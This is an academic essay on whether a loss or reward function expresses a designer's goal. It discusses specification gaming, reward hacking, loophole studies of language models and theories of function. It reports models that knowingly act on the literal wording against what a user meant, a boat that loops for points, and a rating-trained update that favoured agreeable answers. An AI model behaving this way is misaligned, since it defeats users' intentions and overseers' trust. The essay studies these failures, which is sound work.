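A worker who understands what her employer meant can still choose to follow only the letter of the contract. Children often do this. Bridgers and colleagues surveyed 260 parents about 425 children and found that 60% of the children used loopholes or had in the past. They typically started at age five or six and did it most at seven or eight. One child, told to do some reading, read a single sentence. Another, told to stop jumping on "that couch", moved to a different couch.

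Using a loophole seems safer than refusing. When Bridgers and colleagues asked 55 adults to rate how much trouble a child would get into, on a scale from 0 to 3, the adults rated children who used a loophole about 0.65 points lower than children who simply disobeyed. They also expected parents to find loopholes funnier than disobedience. In a pilot study with 20 children, some of the older ones could explain the trick. One said that a girl was doing what her mother had said but not exactly what she had meant. Leniency towards loopholes has limits, as Parece, Bridgers and colleagues (2023) report in *Skirting the Sacred* that an intentional misunderstanding seems worse when it also breaks a moral rule.

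This explanation doesn't apply to the robot arm that flipped the Lego brick. Murthy, Bridgers and colleagues point out in *Comparing the Evaluation and Production of Loophole Behavior* that people who use a loophole understand what the other person wants and choose a different interpretation. They warn that describing AI systems as doing this anthropomorphises them. The reward was the only information the program that trained the arm had about what Popov and colleagues wanted. It couldn't pretend to misunderstand them, and it didn't risk being scolded.

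Language models are different because they can often work out what people mean. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes a prompt as a "lossy projection" of what the user wants that leaves out assumptions and the options the user has already rejected. A model can sometimes fill in what is missing but may still not act on it.

In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) gave models a stock of objects, such as gold rings, and told them to keep as many as possible while complying with the user. The user then asked for "some". Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, handed over exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials. When asked separately what the user wanted, it always answered more than one. It was no more generous with a stock of 10,000 objects than with 10, although we might expect a person to give more when they have more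 to spare.

In another test, models played a card game with an ambiguous scoring rule of the form "A and B or C". Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the more profitable reading most often, though far from always. Not every model used loopholes, and several gave away more than one object. The experiments show that a system can identify what someone means and still act on the literal words. They don't show that the models had goals of their own, because the models that used loopholes had also been instructed to maximise something, so they were favouring one person's instruction over another's.

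LaCroix argues in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* that AI systems can't be robustly aligned with human values without linguistic communication. A language model reading a prompt may be able to take part in something like this communication. But gradient descent only calculates the slope of the loss and changes the weights, so nothing in ordinary training could understand the loss as a message. The loss can still be evidence of what its designer wants, as a footprint is evidence that someone walked past.

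### The chisel and the statue

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that a loss doesn't represent a goal. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, Turner compares the loss that shapes a network to a sculptor's chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue it carves.

Turner also draws on animal training. An owner teaching a dog to roll over might start by giving it a treat whenever it lies down. The treat makes the dog more likely to lie down again, and she can then train it to roll from that position. She doesn't particularly want the dog to lie down, and the treat isn't a description of rolling over.

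Turner finds it unclear what people mean when they call a loss "aligned" with a goal such as writing good novels. They might mean that only a system that has written a good novel can get a low loss. Or they might mean that using this loss to train a particular network on a particular dataset will produce a system that writes good novels.

Earlier experiments show how different a reward can be from the designer's goal. Popov's robot arm learned nothing when it was rewarded only for stacked bricks, and Sorg's bird found plenty of worms with a reward that was mostly for novelty. If designers choose a reward for the behavior it will produce, they have no reason to require it to resemble their goal.

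Even for a game as simple as noughts and crosses, Turner disputes that a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss captures the goal of a designer who wants a program that wins. A system could also collect this reward by feeding itself a picture of a winning board, without playing at all. Training on this reward does in practice produce a program that plays well, but Turner regards that as a fact about what training does to the program, and sees nothing further that "capturing" the goal could mean.

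Among the researchers who replied to Turner, one from the Alignment Research Center argued that it is still useful to ask whether a system that behaves badly would have a high loss. If it would, gradient descent should correct the behaviour given enough time, so designers would need to worry only about failures of optimisation and disasters that happen before the correction. A system with a low loss in many training environments can also be expected to have a low loss in others.

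This question is clearly useful for the racing boat. The looping boat had an excellent score, so more training on the same score would not have stopped it. But the designers can ask the question without assuming that the score represents a goal. They only have to decide that looping is bad and check how it scores.

A second researcher agreed with much of Turner's argument but thought that a reward can fit the designer's intention better or worse. Even if a system earns reward exactly when it does what the designer wants, it might learn to do so for the wrong reasons. But on this view, switching to a reward that sometimes encourages the wrong behaviour would make matters worse.

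The bird and the robot arm are counterexamples to that last claim, since each did better with a reward that wasn't given only for what the designer wanted. The claim is more plausible for a system that already does the right thing often enough to learn from it. Also rewarding such a system for circling a lagoon has an obvious drawback and no clear advantage.

Turner's view gives the simplest explanation of penalties and other training aids. An engineer who adds weight decay wants a filter that works on new mail, and it would be strange to interpret the penalty as a statement about weights. Similarly, KataGo's extra predictions help shape the network and then go unused.

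Inverse reward design can explain some of these cases too, because it also evaluates a written reward by the behaviour it leads to. A system that accounted for the bird's limitations could infer from the novelty reward that the designer might want worms, since that reward gets so many of them. But it couldn't rule out that the designer simply likes variety, because the reward produces plenty of that as well.

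Specification gaming is harder to describe without mentioning what the designer meant. Turner can explain why the boat looped, since training strengthened whatever earned points, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI called the reward faulty. Whether a chisel is the wrong tool depends on what the sculptor is trying to make, and Clark and Amodei were trying to make a boat that would finish the race.

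A student who copies the spam filter's loss from a tutorial hasn't chosen it for how the filter will sort mail. Inverse reward design would be a mistake here because it assumes that someone made that choice. With the same data and starting weights, though, the loss would change the student's filter in the same way as the engineer's.

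## Is the written loss the goal of the training process?

The loss changes the student's filter just as it changes the engineer's, so perhaps a low loss is the goal of the training process rather than of the person who started it.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) provides terms for this proposal. It calls the learning algorithm the "base optimizer" and the criterion that algorithm uses to select between possible systems the "base objective". A system counts as an optimiser if it searches through possibilities for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly contains. Gradient descent qualifies because it searches through parameter settings. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but doesn't qualify, because its designer did the searching. A rolling ball doesn't qualify either, because it doesn't search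 for anything.

Hubinger and colleagues use "goal" for whatever an optimiser optimises for, and they generally treat the base optimiser as a straightforward algorithm, not an intelligent agent. In this weak sense, a low loss seems to be the goal of training almost by definition.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* describes the base objective as the criterion the algorithm actually uses, but equates it with the loss function that someone specified when discussing whether it matches the programmers' intentions. The two descriptions agree only if training descends the specified loss, and several widely used methods don't quite do this.

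### Learning from a moving target

In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) argues that learning differs from other processes, such as wear and tear on a robot, because it improves performance on some objective function. One of Gershman's examples is temporal-difference (TD) learning, a standard way for an agent to predict how much reward it will collect from each state. Strictly speaking, TD learning does not minimise the expected squared error of its predictions, although Gershman describes it that way.

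Let V(s) be the predicted total reward from state s. After moving from s to s′ and receiving reward r, the program computes an error δ and changes each parameter θ:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

θ → θ + α · δ · ∂V(s)/∂θ

Here γ is the discount and α is the learning rate. The program treats r + γV(s′) as the target for V(s), although V(s′) is also one of its predictions, and it ignores the effect of θ on V(s′). *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that researchers call such methods "semi-gradient" because they use only part of the gradient, and credits Barnard (1993) with showing that they are not true gradient descent.

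Suppose a game always goes from state A to state B with no reward, then ends with a reward of 1. With a discount of 0.9, the correct predictions are 0.9 for A and 1 for B. If the program currently predicts a = 0 and b = 1, TD learning raises a and leaves b alone. The squared errors add up to

(0.9b − a)² + (1 − b)²

Gradient descent on this sum would also lower b, even though b is already correct, because doing so brings the two predictions closer together.

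TD learning doesn't descend any other function in this game either. For any smooth function of a and b, the slope for a changes with b at the same rate as the slope for b changes with a. TD learning changes a in proportion to 0.9b − a, which rises by 0.9 for each unit of b. It changes b in proportion to 1 − b, which doesn't depend on a. The two rates are 0.9 and 0, so no smooth function has these slopes.

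*On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD* (Settai, Kozuno and Ito, 2026) describes the process as pursuing a moving objective. If we freeze the target r + γV(s′), each update is an ordinary step towards it. But the update also changes the predictions used to compute the next target.

Because the target moves as the program learns, the predictions can grow without limit. Suppose a single parameter θ gives predictions of θ for A and 2θ for B, there are no rewards, and the program learns only from moves from A to B. The correct value of θ is 0. If θ is 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the error δ is 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8, so with α = 0.1 the program raises θ to 1.08. The error is then 0.864, and it keeps growing. Settai and colleagues prove that, for a very wide two-layer network, enough noise and regularisation can prevent this, though the final predictions are then slightly biased. *Stochastic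 Approximation with Markov Noise* (2020) describes GTD2, one of several algorithms designed to follow the gradient of a stated objective.

Policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's choices directly, have a similar problem. The gradient of the discounted total reward applies the discount twice, once to rewards that come long after an action and once to actions late in the episode. Many programs leave out the second discount. Nota and Thomas (2019) prove in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that the resulting update need not be the gradient of any function. They reviewed eight algorithms in a popular software library, including PPO, and found that every implementation left out the second discount. Only one of the eight papers that introduced the algorithms acknowledged the omission.

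In one of their examples, an agent chooses twice between actions a₁ and a₂, and a single parameter sets the probability of a₁ both times. On the first choice, a₁ earns 2 points more than a₂. On the second, it earns 4 fewer immediately but 200 more later. With a discount of 0, only the first choice should count, so a₁ is better, as it is when all rewards count equally. But at that discount the usual update counts the immediate reward from both choices, 2 points for a₁ and 4 against it, so the agent learns to choose a₂ and gets the lowest possible total by either measure. A discount of 0 is extreme, and the example doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

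### A penalty outside the loss

Training can also depart from the written loss when the loss is an ordinary fixed function. Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, divides each parameter's slope by the recent typical size of that slope, so that parameters with small slopes don't move much more slowly than the rest. If the loss includes a penalty on large weights, Adam divides the penalty's slope too. Suppose two weights have the same penalty slope, 0.1, but the typical size of the total slope is 10 for the first and 0.1 for the second. After the division, the penalty pulls on the second weight 100 times as hard as on the first.

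Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, avoid this by taking the penalty out of the loss and shrinking the weights in a separate part of the update. With m for the average of a weight's recent slopes and v for the average of their squares, their method, AdamW, is roughly

w → w − ε · m/√v − ε · λ · w

In plain gradient descent, shrinking the weights in a separate step has the same effect as adding a squared penalty to the loss. Loshchilov and Hutter prove that for methods that scale each parameter's update differently, no strength of the squared penalty gives the same updates as shrinking the weights separately.

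*Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) states that AdamW is now the default in many deep-learning frameworks. An engineer using it can therefore write a loss with no penalty and still get a model whose weights don't minimise that loss. In *Cautious Weight Decay*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) give an analysis suggesting that AdamW minimises the loss while keeping every weight between −1/λ and 1/λ, though they can't prove that AdamW converges. In the earlier example with a training error of (w − 2)² and λ = 0.25, the squared penalty pulled the weight down to 1.6, whereas a limit of 4 would leave it at 2.

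Chen and colleagues treat the difference between the written loss and what AdamW lowers as a problem to fix. Their version of AdamW shrinks a weight only when shrinking it doesn't oppose the rest of the update, so training can settle only where the slope of the original loss is zero. It also gave a lower final loss on held-out text than standard AdamW for language models with 338 million to 2 billion parameters.

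### The size of the steps

Even plain gradient descent doesn't exactly follow the path of steepest descent, because it moves in steps. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, show that with a step size of h it stays closer to the smooth downhill path on a different function:

L + (h/4)‖∇L‖²

where L is the written loss and ‖∇L‖² is the sum of its squared slopes.

If L = w²/2, one step of gradient descent from w = 1 with step size h = 0.2 takes w to 0.8. Following the slope of L smoothly for time h takes w to 0.819, while following the slope of the modified function for the same time takes it to 0.803.

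The extra term is zero wherever the slope is zero, so the modified function has the same global minima as L. But the term can affect which minimum training reaches. Barrett and Dherin use a model that predicts y as a·b·x. If x and y are both 1, every pair with ab = 1 has zero loss, including a = b = 1 and a = 4, b = 0.25. Although nobody had added a penalty on a² + b², larger steps in their experiments led to minima where this sum was smaller, which favours the first pair.

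How much this counts against the proposal depends on what we compare the training steps with. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that each step of gradient descent on the full dataset goes exactly along the slope of L. The extra term appears only when we compare the steps with a smooth path. Someone who thinks L is the goal of training can fairly say that each step is in the best direction but goes too far.

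The formula is also only an approximation, and it fails if the steps are too large. When the loss is kw²/2, each step multiplies w by 1 − hk. With h = 0.2 and a curvature k of 11, this factor is −1.2, so w jumps to the other side of the minimum and the loss rises by 44%. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that much of deep-learning training takes place with the curvature at about 2/h, the value above which the loss rises in this example. One proposal describes training there as smooth descent on the loss with the curvature kept below 2/h. *Edge Flow* (2026) reports that the loss has pronounced spikes in this regime but still falls on average.

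### What does reasoning training maximise?

In reasoning training, developers often give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that some methods using this reward maximise the share of correct answers, as one would naturally expect, but others do not.

All the methods they study sample several answers to each question, weight each answer, and adjust the model by an amount that depends on the weights. Let p be the model's probability of answering a question correctly. REINFORCE, the simplest method, uses the reward itself as the weight, and its updates on average follow the slope of p. Rejection sampling keeps only the correct answers and averages over them, so its updates approximately follow the slope of ln p.

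GRPO, which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, subtracts the average reward for the question and divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. For rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). With many samples, the update therefore follows

∇p / √(p(1 − p))

which is the slope of 2 arcsin √p.

These functions all rise with p, so they rank models the same way on a single question, but they can rank them differently when the training set has more than one. The table shows three hypothetical models' chances of answering two questions correctly and each function's average value, with the highest in bold.

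| Method and its function | 60% and 60% | 90% and 35% | 100% and 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE: p | 0.600 | **0.625** | 0.575 |
| Rejection sampling: ln p | **−0.51** | −0.58 | −0.95 |
| GRPO: 2 arcsin √p | 1.77 | 1.88 | **1.97** |

The function GRPO optimizes is highest for the model with the fewest correct answers overall, because it gives extra weight to improvements on questions a model almost always or almost never answers correctly. Raising the probability of a correct answer by one percentage point counts about five times as much at 1% or 99% as at 50%.

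Davis and Recht report that designers usually justify the weights as a way to reduce random variation in the updates. They do not suggest that any designer wanted to maximise an arcsine, and they see no reason to prefer any of these functions to p itself. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) confirms the arcsine result and shows that Dr. GRPO, a later version without the division, optimises the plain success rate.

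The practical difference between the three functions may be small. A model that answered every question correctly would maximise all of them, and Davis and Recht compare choosing between them to choosing between hinge loss and logistic loss. But when a developer switches from REINFORCE to GRPO, training optimises a different function even though the written reward is unchanged.

### Which function is "the" loss?

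Even when training follows the slope of a loss, it may be unclear which loss that is. The spam filter's first update lowered the loss on one spam message from 0.69 to 0.31. Suppose the collection also has nine genuine messages that contain "prize" and come from strangers, as the spam message does. The same update raises the loss on each of these from 0.69 to 1.31, so the average over all ten messages rises from 0.69 to 1.21.

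The engineer cares most about the expected loss on future mail, which the program can't compute. The average loss over the whole collection stays the same function throughout training, but a program that works in batches doesn't ever have to calculate it. It does calculate the batch loss at every step, but that function changes each time. There may also be a penalty, and it isn't obvious whether that counts as part of "the" loss.

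Daniel Kokotajlo raised a similar problem about GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in *What exactly is GPT-3's base objective?* The objective could be to predict the next word, to predict it assuming the text is typical of the internet in 2019, or to predict it assuming the text is a random sample from GPT-3's training data. The last is closest to what OpenAI did. But by the same reasoning, the objective would exclude any text in the dataset that training happened to skip. And if the objective covers only the training data, it can't be used to judge how well GPT-3 does on a sentence a user has just made up.

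One reply to *What exactly is GPT-3's base objective?* accepts this consequence, holding that there is no fact of the matter about text outside the training data. Another rejects the question and suggests asking instead what kind of model the designers hoped to get, and why they expected training to produce it. Those questions may be more useful for judging whether a model is safe, but they concern the designers' goals and attribute none to the training process itself.

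### Is approximate pursuit enough?

A defender of the proposal can reply that pursuing a goal approximately still counts as pursuing it. Someone who takes a detour or a wrong turn on the way to the station is still going there.

This is a good reply to much of the evidence. If the program picks its batches at random, their slopes average to the slope of the loss on the whole dataset, so updates that raise that loss tend to cancel out. The spikes near the stability limit don't stop the loss from falling over time. GRPO nearly always improves the success rate too, though it distributes the improvement differently from REINFORCE.

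We can say that a lost walker is going to the station because she would turn round if she learned that it was behind her. It is harder to say that the written loss is the goal of training for the agent that Nota and Thomas describe. That agent moves steadily towards the worst possible policy, and its training program does nothing to correct the direction. Similarly, AdamW doesn't check whether shrinking a weight has raised the loss. When training departs from the written loss, it is usually people who notice and change the method, as Chen and colleagues did.

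The defender could instead say that the goal is whatever function the updates follow, such as the arcsine for GRPO. The updates would then follow the goal exactly, or almost exactly, but TD learning and the common policy-gradient update may have no such function.

*Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting* (Liu and Olshevsky, 2020) gives a partial answer for TD learning. It considers a model whose predictions are weighted sums of fixed features and which learns from states in proportion to how often the agent visits them. For this model, Liu and Olshevsky find a function on which gradient descent would move the parameters towards their final values at the same rate as the average TD update, up to a constant factor, although the two may point in different directions. They describe TD learning as attempting, on average, to minimise this function. But the function measures how far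 the current predictions are from the ones TD learning will end up with, so nobody could calculate its value before knowing those final predictions.

The other effective functions have a similar drawback, because nobody specified them in advance. Gradient descent was more than a century old when Barrett and Dherin derived their extra term. GRPO was already in use when Davis and Recht found that it performs gradient ascent on an arcsine function. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) derives corrections for Adam and a related method, so the effective function also depends on which optimiser the engineer picks.

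This is a serious problem, because training was supposed to differ from a rolling ball in having its goal specified in advance. Davis and Recht started from GRPO's update rule and worked out what it maximises, much as a physicist works out what a ball minimises from the way it moves. A person can write a rule without knowing what follows from it, so the defender can't claim that whoever wrote the update rule also specified the arcsine just because it follows mathematically from the rule. GRPO's code divides by a standard deviation, and nothing in it describes an arcsine.

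The proposal that the written loss is the training process's goal is most convincing for plain gradient descent on a fixed dataset, where the program contains the loss and uses its slope at every step. Even there, the process has a goal only in the limited sense that Hubinger and colleagues define. If the loss stops falling, the program keeps applying the same rule, while the engineer tries a different learning rate or a new model.

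The written loss might also be the trained model's goal, but a low training loss doesn't settle what the model pursues. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things would get the same reward in those mazes. After training, when the reward no longer affects what either agent does, they would behave differently in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors.

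## Can a loss set a standard that is nobody's goal?

Suppose the student who copied the spam filter's loss from a tutorial uses it to train a filter, sees that the code runs and forgets about the filter. Later a disk error changes some of the weights, and the average loss on new mail rises from 0.3 to 0.9. Nobody wants this filter to sort mail, and the training program stopped long ago. Yet it seems natural to say that the filter now works badly.

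People make similar judgements about organs. A heart that can't pump has failed at something, although a heart has no goals. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) treats having a goal and having a function as two ways of being subject to a norm, meaning any standard of success that isn't arbitrary. A glacier isn't subject to a norm in either way, because it isn't supposed to do anything.

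Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, points out that we can sensibly ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. Even when something has both a function and a goal, the two can differ. Okasha takes an example from the philosopher Larry Wright, in which freshwater plankton move up and down during the day to keep the light around them roughly constant. An experimenter with a lamp can confirm that they respond to light, so constant light is the goal of the behaviour. Its function is more likely to be something that accompanies the right level of light, such as avoiding predators.

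According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, philosophers who rely on standards that nobody set usually regard them as descriptive. For example, to say that a gland is supposed to secrete melatonin doesn't imply that anyone ought to do anything about it.

### What training selects for

Hearts make a thumping noise as well as pumping blood, but only pumping is their function. The usual explanation is that pumping helped the ancestors of today's animals survive and reproduce, which is part of why hearts exist, whereas the noise was a side effect. Millikan, a philosopher who developed this account, uses "proper function" to mean what earlier versions of an organ did that helps explain why the organ exists now. A diseased heart still has the function of pumping, because its function depends on what earlier hearts did.

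Something can persist because of its effects without having a function. Butlin repeats a well-known example in which a leak in a gas hose persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it, yet nobody thinks the leak is for poisoning people. The philosopher Nicholas Shea therefore limits functions to things with one of a few kinds of history, including natural selection and learning from feedback. Butlin adopts both because, unlike the process that preserves the leak, they can build up complex abilities that reliably bring about particular results.

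*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes language model training as a form of artificial selection. The comparison isn't exact, because gradient descent repeatedly adjusts one set of weights instead of choosing among many. Some philosophers would count a process as selection if it merely keeps some features and changes others, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no agreement on how far to extend the idea.

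If training does count as selection, there is a strong case that the written loss sets the filter's standard, whatever the designer wanted, because the program kept or changed weights according to their effect on the loss. The student's filter has the same kind of history as the engineer's, so it too has the function of giving high probabilities to the right labels. After the disk error it performs this function badly, even though performing it well is nobody's goal.

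This claim depends on how training went. AdamW shrinks weights in a way that isn't part of the written loss, so a historical account of its results would have to include the shrinking. The account also oddly implies that an untrained filter with every weight at zero, and a loss of 0.69, isn't failing to do what training selected its weights for, because training hasn't selected anything yet.

### When does a trained system have a goal?

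Butlin's account of goals begins with the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory of action. Suppose a bird enters a certain visual state when it sees red pellets, and pecks at them. If the pellets taste good, it learns to peck whenever it is in that state. Dretske counts this learned pecking as an action because the bird learned it partly as a result of the link between the visual state and red pellets.

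Butlin objects that Dretske's conditions make too many systems agents. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. Some pattern of activity inside it correlates with pictures of pandas, and it learned to answer "panda" partly because of that correlation. AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions, but Butlin thinks it pursues no goal and merely performs the function of classifying images.

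Butlin thinks AlexNet has no way of learning to do one thing for the sake of a later result. In supervised learning, the program compares each answer with the correct one, and the answer has no effect on which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, an action changes the situation the agent faces next, and training takes this into account.

Suppose a boat can stay on course for 1 point, or leave the course for no points and then hit a target worth 10. Q-learning, a common method, keeps an estimate of the total reward that will follow each action. With a discount of 0.9, once the program has learned that hitting the target is worth 10, it raises its estimate for leaving the course towards 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The boat then leaves the course because of the reward that follows.

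Butlin concludes that systems trained by reinforcement learning have goals and that systems trained only by supervised learning don't. The spam filter therefore has a function but no goal, while the racing boat has the goal of collecting more reward. Butlin uses "goal" in a thin sense, and says he isn't describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind.

Butlin's view makes a system's goals depend on its past as well as its behaviour. He accepts that if engineers recorded everything the boat did and used supervised learning to train a second system to copy it, the copy would steer in the same way but have no goal. He also holds that a system keeps its goals after its engineers stop training it, since its outputs still result from the earlier learning. A language model that has only learned to predict the next word has no goal on this view, because its guesses during training never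 affected the text it saw next.

Butlin's view therefore supports the idea that a supervised learning loss can set a standard that is nobody's goal. In reinforcement learning, the standard is also the trained system's goal, even if no person shares it.

### Flies or small dark things?

A frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving, and in its habitat that is usually a fly. The philosopher Jerry Fodor used this to argue that evolutionary history can't determine what a trait is for. If every small dark moving thing that frogs met was a fly, snapping at flies was exactly as useful as snapping at small dark moving things. Yet a frog that snaps at a moving bead has made a mistake if it is supposed to catch flies, but not if it is supposed to catch small dark moving things.

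The standard reply is that a trait's function depends on which of its effects caused it to spread. Hearts spread because they pumped blood, not because they thumped. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this isn't enough, because the frog got fed by detecting small dark moving things, and so both the detecting and the food helped the trait spread.

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, follows Shea in holding that the frog's visual state represents flies or food, since frogs kept the habit of snapping only because what they snapped at tended to be nutritious. The philosopher Karen Neander holds that the state represents something small, dark and moving. She argues that a frog's visual system has never been able to respond to nutritional value, so evolution can't have selected it for doing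 so. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, argues that none of the existing accounts solves the problem, and proposes another.

We can similarly ask whether the boat is supposed to finish the race or collect points. History gives a clearer answer here than for the frog. If small dark things had stopped being edible, frogs that lived by snapping at them would have starved. But if the course had lacked a finish line, the looping boat would have earned just as many points. Finishing played no part in reinforcing the loop, so on the historical account the boat is for collecting points.

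The imaginary agent that Hubinger and colleagues describe is a closer match to the frog. It earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. Suppose it finds the doors by heading for anything red. Shea's approach suggests that it is supposed to reach doors, since doors earned the reward. Neander's reasoning, extended from perception to this case, suggests that it is supposed to respond to red things, since it can't recognise doors in any other way. If it later heads for a red wall and ignores a blue door, the two approaches give different answers about whether it has failed. The written reward mentions only doors, but on a historical account the answer also depends on what the agent was able to respond to.

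Williams applies the historical approach to the loss functions of language models. Suppose Poland moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but hardly anyone had heard. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would be wrong about the capital, but it would have given the word people were most likely to write. Williams argues that this answer is a success for a model trained only on next-token prediction. True answers are often the likely ones, but that training would not discourage a likely answer that was false.

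Developers often train models further on people's ratings of their answers. Williams argues that this can give a model the task of answering truthfully, because raters mark an answer down for being false, so its falsity helps to cause the change in the weights. This seems right when the raters know the facts. But raters can also reward an answer for being agreeable, as OpenAI believes happened with its withdrawn GPT-4o update. If that happened, training selected partly for pleasing the raters, even though OpenAI didn't want it to.

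Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, objects to extending historical theories of meaning to language models at all. These theories became credible by explaining creatures that have no language and that evolution selected for things like feeding and fleeing. Cojocariu argues that they explain much less about systems selected for producing suitable language. This objection is stronger against claims about what a model's internal states mean than against the claim that a damaged spam filter works badly.

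Even if we accept the historical account, the written loss is only part of a system's history. The spam filter's engineer may have trained twenty versions and kept the one that misfiled the fewest messages. If so, the filter is in use partly because it misfiles few messages, although no training update used that error count. Her choice is then relevant for the same reason the loss is.

### What people use the system for

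Hammers also have functions, and the obvious explanation is that people make and use them to drive nails. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, an abstract for a 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, applies this idea to AI by proposing that a system has the "deployment function" of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its developers trained it only to predict the next token.

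One difficulty is that engineers don't design the inner parts of a neural network, which take shape during training. According to the abstract, Hurshman (2024) argues that these parts have no functions that come from anyone's intentions, because the engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how the parts work.

The abstract's reply is the example of Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater. Minerals inside it form tiny plates that resist fractures. The Romans didn't know about the plates, but they wanted concrete that would last in the sea, and the plates help it last. According to the abstract, forming the plates is therefore a function of the minerals. Similarly, part of a network can have a function because it helps the whole system do what people use it for, even if nobody knows the part exists.

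The reply is convincing for parts that help, but it is less clear what to say about parts that don't. Suppose part of the boat's network detects targets as they reappear in the lagoon. On the historical account this part works perfectly, because it does exactly what training shaped it to do. But it helps keep the boat from finishing, so if the boat is for racing, the part has no deployment function. According to the abstract, a part can malfunction by failing to make its "characteristic" contribution, but this part may never have contributed to racing.

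If Clark and Amodei designed the boat to finish races, then on this account the looping boat is malfunctioning, even if its score is high. The written reward is only part of the mechanism they used to produce a racing boat. We can say that the reward failed too, since they used it to try to train a boat that finishes. Weight decay also fits the account easily, since its function is to help produce a filter that sorts new mail well.

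The verdict on the student's filter is now different. It isn't failing at anything after the disk error, because nobody uses it to sort mail. The student used it only to check that some code ran, and it served that purpose. Anyone who still thinks it works badly must be relying on the historical account or thinking of what such filters are usually for.

The abstract's main argument against historical functions is that researchers who study the inside of AI models usually want explanations that help them predict failures and make the models more useful. They therefore care about the tasks people use the models for now. This is a good reason to judge the boat by whether it finishes. But predicting where the boat will steer next requires knowing that training rewarded it for hitting targets, so the history can also matter for practical purposes.

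Designers' intentions also don't fully determine what an artifact is. Koslicki (2023), in *Artifacts and the Limits of Agentive Authority*, considers the possibility that Alexander Graham Bell intended his telephone as an aid for people with poor hearing. Later users made it a device for talking over long distances, and it seems wrong to insist that every telephone is really a hearing aid. Similarly, someone who hangs a pen by the window and declares it a thermometer hasn't made a thermometer, not even a faulty one.

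A defender of designers' authority could describe Bell's intention more generally, as making a device that turns sound into electrical signals. Koslicki replies that this misdescribes Bell's intention if he had something more specific in mind. Someone could similarly suggest that OpenAI wanted only a boat that did well at CoastRunners, which would cover both finishing the race and collecting points. The same reply works here, because Clark and Amodei also had something more specific in mind.

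Deployment functions depend on users as well as designers, so they can account for the telephone example. But this means one system can have several functions at once. The looping boat works well for a researcher who is testing a learning algorithm, but not for someone who wants to watch a race.

### Derived goals with different content

Some philosophers would say that the boat has goals only because its designers do. Berkich (2018) sets out this view in *Machine Intentions*. On this view, a machine's agency derives from its designer's, even when its behaviour surprises the designer. He takes the main argument from a 1981 paper by Lynne Rudder Baker. Baker argued that something must be able to form intentions in order to act, and that this requires being able to think of itself in the first person, as in "I shall do this". She held that machines can't think of themselves this way because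 they only transform inputs according to rules.

Berkich presents this argument to resist it. He doubts that forming an intention requires so much. A caveman who had to think "I shall climb this tree" before escaping from a sabre-toothed tiger would lose seconds he needed. He also thinks Baker's picture of programming is too narrow. It fits a toy car that follows a route cut into a plastic disk, but engineers can also build machines that learn, or let programs evolve without knowing how they work. NASA's Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity received their destinations from mission control, then mapped the obstacles and slopes and chose their own routes. Berkich considers this a very crude form of intention, though he says the claim needs further argument.

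Neither Baker's argument nor Berkich's reply covers cases where the goal given to a machine differs from the one its designer intended. The sceptic Berkich describes believes that a robot's design specification completely determines its purpose and ties the robot to its designer's intentions. These two ideas conflict in the case of the boat, because the specification was to maximise the score and the intention was to finish the race. If the boat's purpose comes from the specification, it isn't what the designers wanted, and if it comes from their intention, the specification doesn't determine it.

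A change of content needn't break the connection with the designer. The rovers' routes weren't in their instructions, but each was a way of reaching the destination mission control had chosen, whereas the boat's loop isn't a way of finishing the race.

We can say that the boat's goal came from its designers without saying that they shared it. Suppose someone copies out their grandmother's soup recipe and writes "tablespoon" of salt instead of "teaspoon". The copy comes from the grandmother's goals and sets a standard that a cook can meet perfectly, but nobody ever wanted soup that salty.

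The boat's designers deliberately chose the score as its reward, so the reward wasn't a copying mistake. They wanted a high score as a means, and only as long as it went with finishing the race. The score doesn't include that condition, so the goal they gave the boat was different from their own.

This is a problem for the view that a system gets its goal from its designers. That view plausibly explains why the boat has the score as a standard at all. But we can't conclude that the designers had the same goal, because a derived goal may leave out a condition that mattered to them.

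### Hammers, amulets and the racing boat

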